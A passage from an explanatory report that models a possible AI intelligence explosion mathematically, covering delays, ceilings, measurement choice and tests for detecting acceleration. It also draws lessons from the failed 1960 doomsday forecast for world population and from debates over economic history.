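For the first 21 months, the system with delayed feedback is behind the plain exponential. Ideas get harder to find as soon as researchers use up the easy ones, but the extra labour that should make up for this arrives three months late. An observer who compared the two at 18 months would conclude that the feedback was too weak to matter, but by 36 months the system with feedback would be ahead by a factor of almost twenty. How long it stays behind depends partly on the assumption that capability was constant just before time 0.

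The theorem covers only systems in which all the feedback is subject to the delay. Improvements that help research at once, such as better instructions to an existing model, could in principle produce a blow-up by themselves. In his argument about scaffolding, Ord expects such quick gains to run out unless slower improvements keep renewing them. A shrinking delay also makes a blow-up possible, but only if it approaches zero fast enough.

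### Adding a ceiling

A limit on capability can be added to the quadratic-growth model with one more factor:

dA/dt = kA² × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the equation behaves like the original. As A approaches K, the factor falls to zero and growth stops.

The growth rate is now kA × (1 − A/K). It rises until capability reaches half the ceiling, peaks there at kK/4, and then falls, so the highest growth rate is proportional to the ceiling. The table, calculated for this report, uses k = 0.1 and a starting capability of 1, as in the original ten-year example.

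| Ceiling K | Doubling time at the start | Shortest doubling time | Year in which growth peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 years | 2.8 years | 10.2 |
| 100 | 7.0 years | 3.3 months | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 years | 10 days | 10.0 |

If capability is already at half its ceiling, growth never speeds up. If the ceiling is 10 times the starting level, growth peaks at almost three times its initial rate, which people might experience as a decade of strong progress. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, growth peaks at 250 times its initial rate.

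Early progress gives almost no information about which of these futures will happen, because a ceiling of 100 changes the initial growth rate by 1 per cent and a ceiling of 1,000 changes it by 0.1 per cent. Both differences are far too small to measure.

The date of fastest growth hardly depends on the ceiling either. For any ceiling at least ten times the starting level, growth peaks within 5 per cent of the original blow-up time t\*, so t\* still approximates that date in the capped model. A forecaster could be right about the date and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how far the level rises.

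With a ceiling of a million, the equation gives a shortest doubling time of about 15 minutes. No laboratory could train and install a new model in that time, so the minimum generation time would limit growth long before the ceiling did.

### How far away the ceiling is

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that friction in natural systems usually turns hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve well before the date when it would become infinite. They consider it unknown where this slowdown would begin for AI research done by AI.

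Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of that chip. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. The first self-improving system may also have weaknesses that its successors inherit, stalling progress early. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

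Forethought argues that the ceiling is distant. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but that is no reason to think they are close to the maximum possible intelligence. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first AI systems able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. If so, there is a lot of room to make training more efficient.

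These are good reasons to doubt that progress would stop just above human level, but they don't show how much further it would go. The brain comparison, for instance, concerns training efficiency. A system could take a thousandth of the compute to train and still be no better at the research tasks that further progress depends on.

A lack of better training data could be a ceiling on progress or only a delay. Developers improve their data by paying human experts and by having AI rebuild software that people wrote, but neither method works once AI is better than those people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow progress without ending it, because AI systems can already produce better-than-human data through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). That method works best where a computer can check the answer. Ord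 warns that performance may level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited computing power.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling and gets a path in four phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3.

In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at its familiar rate. In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work and each round gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, the rounds are as short as they can get, and capability grows exponentially again, but at the faster pace of AI research. In phase 3, capability approaches its ceiling and growth slows, so the exponential in phase 2 was the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

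The quadratic-growth model can describe at most part of phase 1. Towards the end of that phase, the growth rate rises by less each year because the rounds are approaching their minimum length. A curve fitted to the middle of phase 1 would therefore predict a blow-up even as the actual growth rate was levelling off.

Phase 2 depends on each round improving capability by a constant percentage, an assumption Ord finds plausible but doesn't test. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth after phase 1 would be linear. If the gains kept growing as they do under the rule A + A², growth would keep accelerating until the ceiling stopped it, and there would be no second exponential phase. The capped equation also lacks this phase, because its growth goes straight from acceleration to slowdown.

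With all these changes, growth still starts slowly and accelerates later, provided that the ceiling is far enough above the present level, but it no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. The pure model's blow-up date remains a fairly good estimate of when the steep climb comes if there is a ceiling, but it is too early if there are delays. One-year rounds turned a ten-year wait into about fourteen years. Slow growth today is therefore, if anything, stronger evidence against a steep climb next year than it was in the pure model, but it is weaker evidence about the more distant future, because delayed feedback can look like no feedback for a long time.

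Ruling out infinite growth may not provide much comfort. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Those figures would show how much shorter the rounds can get, which a capability trend does not.

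## Choosing a measure and testing it for acceleration

To test a record of AI progress for acceleration, researchers first have to choose which measure of capability A stands for. Many are possible, and the growth exponent p depends on the choice.

### Rescaling

Suppose that one laboratory reports capability as A, which follows dA/dt = kA², and another reports the square of the same number, M = A². Then

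dM/dt = 2A × dA/dt = 2kA³ = 2kM^1.5

The second laboratory finds an exponent of 1.5, although both are describing the same systems.

If A has exponent p, then A^q has exponent 1 + (p − 1)/q. Choosing q = p − 1 always gives 2, so any power law with p above 1 becomes quadratic when progress is measured by A^(p−1). With p = 1.39, for example, A^0.39 follows the quadratic-growth model exactly. Whether AI progress is quadratic therefore depends on the measure used.

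A and A² become infinite on the same day, so the blow-up date does not depend on which measure we use. The rule for the time left, 1/((p − 1)g), also gives the same answer in both measures, because squaring A doubles the growth rate g and halves p − 1.

The table, calculated for this report, shows the ten-year path from the first section in four measures.

| Year | A | A² | log₁₀ A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
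| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 25 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 10,000 | 2 | 99% |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Taking the logarithm has a bigger effect than squaring, because it can change the kind of growth. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with strength defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, 400 more points mean ten times the strength. The programs' improvement can therefore be correctly described as linear in Elo or exponential in strength.

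Even taking the logarithm of a measure can't remove a blow-up, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Switching between similar measures doesn't change whether or when a blow-up happens, but it can change whether growth is faster than exponential.

Elo ratings also have an arbitrary zero, which makes percentage growth meaningless. A rise from 1,000 to 1,100 is 10 per cent, but if everybody's rating were 1,000 points higher, the same rise would be 5 per cent. The growth rate g, and with it the exponent, makes sense only for a measure with a natural zero, such as the number of tasks completed per hour.

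Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, overlook this. They propose to estimate the exponent from a capability scale that they build from benchmark errors and set to zero on a reference date, so the scale has no percentage growth rate on that date. They also claim that the exponent stays the same under any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual errors, which the example of A and A² contradicts. Their condition for a blow-up still holds after a change of units or of the zero point, but the exponent does not stay the same.

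### Infinity as a perfect score

The last column of the table differs from the others because it stops at 100 per cent. It also has a practical meaning. Suppose an AI system fails at every task of a certain kind today, and its success rate rises by 10 percentage points a year. The average number of attempts per failure is then 1 in year zero, 2 in year five, 10 in year nine and infinite in year ten. This number follows the quadratic-growth model exactly, with k = 0.1, while the success rate rises in a straight line.

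Ord warns about this kind of measure, using the example of engineers' "mean time between failures". If it goes to infinity, the system has merely stopped making mistakes on the tasks in question. Ord calls an infinity that disappears in another reasonable measure a coordinate singularity, by analogy with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which light can't escape, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remained when they changed coordinates.

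METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has a version of this property. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer work in METR's collection. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples or coming up with new ideas. Other systems could be far better even at the tested skills, solving harder problems with much less computing power. A time horizon that grows toward infinity is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, even if it fits the equation well.

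The most useful measures of recursive self-improvement track what feeds back into research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies have begun to measure how much less computing power they need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. This quantity has a natural zero, and its definition sets no upper limit. It also corresponds to A in the economic models, though it leaves out abilities that no earlier system had, however much computing power it used.

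### The 1/g test

The test for acceleration starts from the growth rate. In a power law g = kA^(p−1), which is the very measure that makes any hyperbolic growth quadratic. So g follows the quadratic-growth model itself, and its reciprocal falls in a straight line:

1/g falls by p − 1 years every year

This is the straight-line fall of doubling times in different units, since a doubling time is 0.69/g.

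To run the test, an observer chooses the measure before looking at the results. Any steadily rising record can be rescaled into an exponential or a hyperbolic curve, so someone who chooses the measure afterwards can pick one that gives the growth pattern they want.

The observer then divides the record into non-overlapping periods and calculates a growth rate for each. The rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the end level to the start level, divided by the length of the period. Overlapping periods would reuse the same data and make one fast year look like several confirmations.

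Finally, the observer plots 1/g at the middle of each period and draws a line through the points. The line has a downward slope of p − 1 and reaches zero at the predicted blow-up date. The table, calculated for this report, applies the test to the ten-year path.

| Period (years) | Rise in A | Growth rate g | 1/g for A | 1/g for A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.00 to 1.25 | 11.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
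| 2–4 | 1.25 to 1.67 | 14.4% | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 4–6 | 1.67 to 2.50 | 20.3% | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 6–8 | 2.50 to 5.00 | 34.7% | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The line for A falls by 1.01 years per year, which gives an exponent of 2.01. The line for A² gives an exponent of 1.51. Both lines reach zero at year 9.9. The small errors arise because the test treats an average over two years as the growth rate at the midpoint.

Other kinds of growth are easy to recognise on the same plot. Exponential growth gives a flat line. Linear growth gives a line that rises by one year per year, because each year's fixed gain is a shrinking percentage of the total. If the growth rate increases without a blow-up, as in Ord's example of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months, 1/g falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

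The way the line bends can matter more than its average slope, especially while people still do most of the research. When human research is included, the slope at any moment equals AI's share of all progress, x/(1 + x) (derived for this text), where x is the feedback ratio. If people alone would double capability every year and x is 1 per cent, the test gives an exponent of 1.01, and extending the line puts the blow-up 144 years away instead of 6.7. At x = 10 per cent, the straight-line estimate is 14 years instead of 3.5, and at 100 per cent it is 1.4 years instead of one. A line that bends downwards over time is the sign of this mistake. Delays instead make the line flatten out before it reaches zero.

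### How the test can mislead

Random errors matter most when the record covers little growth. Suppose capability grows by a steady 10 per cent a year, and someone measures it every two years for eight years with a typical error of 5 per cent. The estimated exponent then has a standard error of about 0.7 (calculated for this text), so the estimate could easily be 1.7 when the true value is 1. Cutting the measurement error to 1 per cent reduces the standard error to 0.14.

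Faster growth helps even more, because the standard error falls with the square of the growth rate. With growth of 100 per cent a year and the original 5 per cent errors, the standard error would be under 0.01. For measures of AI that double every few months, random errors are therefore a smaller risk than changes in what is being measured.

The latest measurement is especially suspect. If it is too high, it makes growth in the last period look too fast, and there is no later period in which the error would show up as a slowdown.

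Jafari and colleagues estimate the exponent differently. They plot the logarithm of the speed of progress against the logarithm of capability and measure the slope. They note that random errors in the data pull this slope towards zero, which makes feedback look weaker than it is. They recommend correcting for this by smoothing the data with a statistical model of the underlying trend, or by using a separate quantity that is correlated with true capability but not with the errors.

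Their decision rule is less convincing. They assume p ≤ 1 unless the estimate exceeds 1 by more than its margin of error. If it doesn't, and power and bandwidth limits also cap growth, they consider a blow-up ruled out. But poor data widen the margin of error, so a laboratory that measured its progress badly would more easily pass the statistical part of the test.

Changing benchmarks can look like acceleration. When systems approach full marks on an old test, researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores may follow a different scale. If the old scores scale as A and the new ones as A^1.5, measured growth jumps from 10 to 15 per cent a year at the switch, even though A is still growing at the same rate. Matching the two tests at a single point aligns their levels but not their growth rates. To compare the rates, researchers have to run both tests on several generations of systems.

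A single jump in the growth rate can do the same, even with a perfect measure. Suppose growth is 10 per cent a year for four years and then, because of a one-off advance, 15 per cent a year for the next four. Over four two-year periods, 1/g is 10, 10, 6.7 and 6.7. A straight line through these points gives an exponent of 1.67 and a blow-up in year 16.5, although growth was exponential both before and after the jump. Jafari and colleagues' remedy is to look for breaks in the trend and fit each side separately, which in this example gives an exponent of 1 on both sides.

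This remedy leaves fewer points on each side of a break. Someone who allows enough breaks can describe any acceleration as a series of jumps. Jumps that get closer together are hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration, and the feedback loop would produce them if each new model sped up research on the next.

### What an ideal observer could detect

In their October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues calculate how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth under very favourable conditions. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and each raises capability by the same percentage.

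The test compares steady growth, in which improvements arrive at a constant average rate, with accelerating growth, in which each improvement makes later ones arrive faster. With p = 1.39, a 1 per cent improvement speeds up later arrivals by 0.4 per cent, and one that doubles capability speeds them up by 31 per cent.

The observer knows exactly when every improvement arrived, what the initial rate was, and how large any acceleration would be. Any acceleration starts on the first day of the record. After a number of improvements fixed in advance, the observer decides once whether growth is accelerating, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error whichever hypothesis is true. The table gives the results for growth that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The rise in capability is calculated for this report.

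| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Months until decision | Rise in capability by then | Average months left | Range (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6-fold | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17-fold | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 512-fold | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000-fold | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can tell after 6.6 months, with about 10 months left. If it comes in doublings, the observer can tell after 17.3 months, with 1.7 months left. If it comes in tenfold improvements, only about eight days are left on average.

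Small improvements give earlier warning because they provide more data. Each one changes the arrival rate only slightly, but the changes add up, and later arrivals provide most of the evidence. If each improvement speeds up later ones by a tenth as much, detecting the acceleration takes only about 4.6 times as many. For the quadratic-growth model with improvements of 1 per cent, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 70 improvements (calculated for this text). By then, capability has doubled and half of the original wait remains.

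Even an observer who knew that an explosion was under way would be uncertain of its date. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left has a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. This range never narrows in relative terms, even if the observer knows every parameter. If a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready in time with 95 per cent probability, preparation has to begin while a doubling takes at least 5.6 months. In the example, a doubling takes 4.5 months at the start, so even preparation begun on the first day would be too late to reach that probability.

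Real observers would need longer than the table shows, because they would not know the initial rate in advance. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that estimating the rate from the same record requires about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each improvement is 1 per cent, the decision would come at about nine months instead of 6.6 (calculated for this text). A monitor who checks after every improvement, instead of deciding once, would also need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

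Even counting improvements is hard. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model. Three were withdrawn a day later after a sign error was discovered. Li and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the gap between producing a candidate result and checking, understanding and using it. Their ideal observer counts only improvements that work. Outsiders can't see these, and even a laboratory may recognise them only months later.

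Li and colleagues' limit applies only to the timing of improvements, so it does not cover direct measurements of the feedback ratio.

### Long waits when the exponent is uncertain

The detection table is for an observer who knows the exponent. Li and colleagues also calculate the waiting time when the exponent is uncertain. They start from an estimate, cited in the working paper by Chan and co-authors, that the returns ratio λ/β has a 90 per cent probability of lying between 0.727 and 2.094. They derive a probability distribution from this interval and again assume that software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research.

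This gives a 74 per cent chance of a blow-up. If one occurs, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15 per cent of cases take more than five years and 7 per cent take more than ten. The wait can exceed five years only if p is below about 1.11.

After a long wait, the chance of waiting at least as long again is about half. Someone who has already waited ten years and is certain that a blow-up will eventually come should therefore expect a median further wait of about ten years.

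Few people should be that certain, and a long wait raises the probability of no blow-up more than that of any other outcome. In these figures, that probability starts at 26 per cent and would reach 70 per cent (calculated for this text) after five years without a blow-up, even before considering the growth rate during those years. The wait begins when AI takes over the research, so slow progress before then does not count. The calculation also depends on the initial interval for the returns ratio, which Li and colleagues do not claim to have validated.

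### Why a finite record can't settle it

Better data would reduce all these problems, but it would not answer Ord's objection that, without assuming a form for the equation, we can't tell from any finite record whether an explosion will happen. Even if progress has been slow at the levels of capability reached so far, faster progress at higher levels can make up for it.

His equation dA/dt = A log A shows how a record can mislead. An observer would estimate an exponent of 1.43 at a capability of 10 and 1.14 at 1,000 (calculated for this text). Both are above 1, although capability never reaches infinity under this equation. An observer could also make the opposite error, because feedback that switches on suddenly does not appear in the earlier record.

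An observer who uses the 1/g test assumes that the straight line continues beyond the last point. The points can show that a straight line fits so far, but only knowledge of how the research works can provide a good reason to expect it to continue.

Ord would still count an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the exponent has been changing. In the A log A example, the fall from 1.43 to 1.14 would be a good reason to doubt the blow-up. The evidence is weakest when the exponent is close to 1, because tiny differences then decide the outcome and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect them.

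Toner and colleagues similarly conclude that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Their report summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to extremely capable AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence for the other.

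One of their examples is that AI models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer and predicted that the models would soon catch up. They disagreed in the same way about the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. This growth could be the start of a feedback loop, or it could come from tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check, in which case progress may stall once AI can do those.

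Ord's limit would apply even if everyone agreed on what the data meant. The disagreement at the workshop could be partly resolved, because some observations would favour one side. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking what human researchers do as AI takes over their old tasks. If these researchers keep finding new work that progress depends on and AI can't yet do, people are likely to remain central to the research. Other useful signs include the size of the tasks that companies hand over to AI, how often people have to step in, and how long companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

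They also propose tests at increasing levels, from software engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and setting the direction of research. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next would give some indication of when it will reach the highest. But at the time of the report they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that clear evidence of progress there might not appear until shortly before AI could do all of the research.

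## Learning from the forecast for world population

The best-known use of the quadratic-growth model is a forecast of world population, and its predicted blow-up date has now passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They wrote that the population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

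### The 1960 fit

In the usual biological models, such as those for fruit flies in a milk bottle, crowding slows growth until the population levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions against natural hazards, and that a larger coalition may be more effective. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N, raised to a power they estimated from data.

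Their data were 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. A least-squares fit gave

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

with the blow-up at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7 per cent. The growth exponent p is 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01, so this is almost exactly the quadratic-growth model. The famous Friday is just the decimal 0.87 converted into a day of the year, and Roodman thinks the authors chose it tongue in cheek.

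They argued that the date was robust. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about ten years, because they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. That 4 per cent refers to time, and over that period they were extrapolating population from three billion people to infinity.

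### How the forecast failed

The rule that the time left is 1/g gives a different date. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) lists average growth rates of 1.8 per cent a year for the 1950s and 2.0 per cent for the 1960s. Using the midpoint, 1.9 per cent, as the rate in 1960 puts the blow-up 52 years later, in 2012 instead of 2026. The dates differ because population was growing faster in 1960 than the fitted curve, which has a growth rate of only 1.5 per cent that year.

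The table repeats the exercise for other decades. Its values were calculated for this report from Kremer's figures and a United Nations projection for 2026. The last column uses the fitted exponent of 2.01.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the 1960 curve | Blow-up date from actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 0.92% | 0.97% | 2033 |
| 1930s | 1.08% | 1.08% | 2027 |
| 1940s | 1.28% | 1.21% | 2022 |
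| 1950s | 1.82% | 1.38% | 2009 |
| 1960s | 2.02% | 1.60% | 2014 |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 1.91% | 2028 |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 2.36% | 2040 |
| 2026 | 0.83% | 268% | 2146 |

World population growth stopped accelerating almost as soon as the paper came out. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak growth rate in 1963, at just over 2 per cent a year, while Roodman puts it in 1968. The fitted curve implied that 1/g would fall by 20 years between the 1960s and the 1980s, but it rose by almost six.

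For a long time, the size of the population did not show this. The post-war surge had put it well above the curve, and in 1980 it was still 12 per cent above (calculated for this text). Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* appeared in *Science* in 1987, although growth had been slower than the curve required for about a decade. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that the curve did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Anyone who checked only the population's size therefore learned that the forecast had failed some twenty years later than someone who checked its growth rate.

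Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for a cut of about that size, to just over two children per family. They thought it would take a deliberate control mechanism, and mentioned ideas such as heavy taxes on larger families. Birth rates fell without any such worldwide mechanism.

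Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations figures, gives a population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026. The 1960 curve gives 479 billion for the same day. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions were a loose justification for the equation. Kremer, an economist, derived it from two more precise assumptions.

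The first assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. An invention takes the same effort to create whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population improves everyone's technology faster. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to its old level, so technology determines how many people the land can support. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of technology.

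Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population:

dN/dt = constant × N²

Kremer's model also allows for ideas getting harder to find. If each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population rises roughly as N^(2/3). The growth exponent is then about 1.67, so population in the model still becomes infinite in a finite time.

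Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC. In these estimates, annual growth rose from 0.0003 per cent at the start to 0.06 per cent just after the year 1 and 2 per cent in the 1960s, with interruptions such as the Black Death. Kremer found that the growth rate was proportional to population over most of history.

Kremer's other test compared societies that had no contact and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people had faster technological progress and population growth. This evidence is valuable because it concerns the cause of the acceleration, not just the shape of one curve. The comparison would not work for modern countries because, as Kremer pointed out, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

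The model can also explain why the acceleration stopped. In its simplest version, population adjusts immediately to technology, so income per person never rises. If population takes time to adjust, faster technological progress raises income per person. And if people with high incomes have fewer children, population growth eventually falls. On this account, the acceleration caused its own end, because technology improved too quickly for population growth to hold incomes down.

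### Roodman's random histories

Gross world product (GWP) has not slowed as much as population, so Roodman applied the hyperbolic model to GWP instead. He thought output was a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

In Roodman's equation, chance events alter the later path, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows. An ordinary curve fit treats each deviation from the curve as a separate error. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one reached infinity by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000.

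He estimated that the growth rate rises roughly as GWP^0.55, a growth exponent of 1.55. In simulations starting from 2019, the median blow-up year was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The estimated chance that no blow-up ever occurs was 1 in 10⁶⁹, assuming the equation itself is correct.

GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.6 per cent a year. With that growth rate and an exponent of 1.55, the rule for the time left gives a somewhat later date for the blow-up, around 2059 (calculated for this text).

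Roodman also looked for signs that the equation was wrong. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated what came next and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. When he repeated this for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, the results would be scattered evenly across the percentiles. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the 19th century and has been slower recently, which is a good reason to distrust both the date and the narrow range around it.

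Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he concluded that if the long-run pattern continued, there would be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. In one of his simulations, however, rapid growth used up natural resources and output collapsed, rather than blowing up or reaching a plateau.

### Whether the early data show a hyperbola

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, disputes that there was a long hyperbolic trend. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older pattern. He considers a single transition from slow to fast growth at least as consistent with the evidence. Robin Hanson (2000) offers a related alternative, describing economic history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last.

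Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's series is not an independent check. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence before 1800, so early gross world product is mostly population multiplied by a constant.

Whether growth appears to have accelerated can depend on a single uncertain estimate. Kremer's table gives 170 million people for the year 1, while the 1960 curve, fitted to other estimates, gives 95 million. The table below, calculated for this report, shows average growth before and after that year under each estimate, using Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC (4 million) and 1500 (425 million).

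| Population in the year 1 | Growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 million | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| 170 million | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 255 million | 0.04% | 0.03% |

With the lowest figure, growth triples. With the highest, which is one and a half times Kremer's, it slows down.

In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he still favoured continuous acceleration over a model with three exponential phases. He thought the three-phase model fitted the data after 1500 terribly, even though its extra parameters should help it fit better even if it is wrong. The data after 1500 are the most reliable, and they show acceleration. Between the 16th century and the 1960s, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold (calculated from Kremer's table). This is close to what the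 quadratic-growth model predicts, although a single long transition could produce the same rise.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to p = 2. A blow-up only requires p above 1, so evidence against p = 2 may not rule one out. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

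Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past. But he noted that episodic acceleration alone does not make a future explosion unlikely. Hanson, for example, extrapolated from earlier phases and projected a next phase in which the economy doubles within days or weeks.

Garfinkel's objection is convincing for the period before 1500, where the data can't distinguish a hyperbola from the alternatives. It doesn't undermine the later acceleration, but anyone relying on that acceleration has about five centuries of usable evidence, not twelve thousand years. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post about the same dispute, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

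### A slow start and a broken link

World population did grow slowly before a long acceleration, and generations of steady growth were a poor guide to what followed. Someone in 1600 who projected the previous century's growth of 0.25 per cent a year would have expected about 1.3 billion people in 1960 (calculated for this text), but there were 3 billion.

We can't infer from human population how often this happens, since people study it partly because it accelerated. Bacteria in a dish also start from small numbers, but then they level off. Human population growth also stopped accelerating when the population was doubling every 34 years, which was extraordinarily fast by historical standards but nowhere near the vertical part of the curve.

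World population growth stopped accelerating because richer families no longer turned extra output into more children. More people still produced more ideas, and more ideas still produced more output. Room and food had not run out, so a forecaster who looked only for such limits would have missed the cause.

The slowdown wasn't foreseeable from the population record either. In the 1950s, growth exceeded the fitted curve by more than in any earlier decade in the table, and the peak was only a few years away. Forecasters needed to check whether families still had more children as they got richer. Kremer's model includes that relationship, which a curve fitted to population alone leaves out.

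The forecast's failure doesn't imply that every feedback loop eventually breaks. Fertility is specific to people, and economic output has kept growing without the extra births. A single forecast also can't establish how often hyperbolic fits fail.

### People and software

The loop in AI software has the same structure, with AI researchers in place of people and chips in place of land. *1960*, an essay by Scott Alexander, describes how the population loop broke. A commenter on the essay suggested that AI could restore the loop, because machines would supply the additional researchers that population growth no longer provides.

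Higher income stopped leading to more people when richer families spent it on things other than children. The link from resources to research is more direct in software, because nobody has to raise and educate a new generation of researchers. But the company still has to choose to use its chips for research, and it could likewise sell the computing power to customers instead.

In another respect, the population loop was stronger. If land's share of output is one third, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, whereas doubling software efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers. Kremer's model therefore still blows up in finite time if each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, while the same assumption about software gives ordinary exponential growth (λ = 1 and β = 1). It is therefore misleading to cite population history as proof that a loop can overcome diminishing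 returns, because the feedback in a software loop is weaker.

More capable AI systems could make up some of the difference. In Kremer's basic model, a person in 1960 is no better at inventing than a person in 10,000 BC, and all the acceleration comes from having more people. AI systems that do research could become more capable as well as more numerous, but population history doesn't measure how much the added capability would contribute.

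## Comparing the model with the AI record

METR's time horizon is the record of AI progress that people most often extrapolate. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on many of the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

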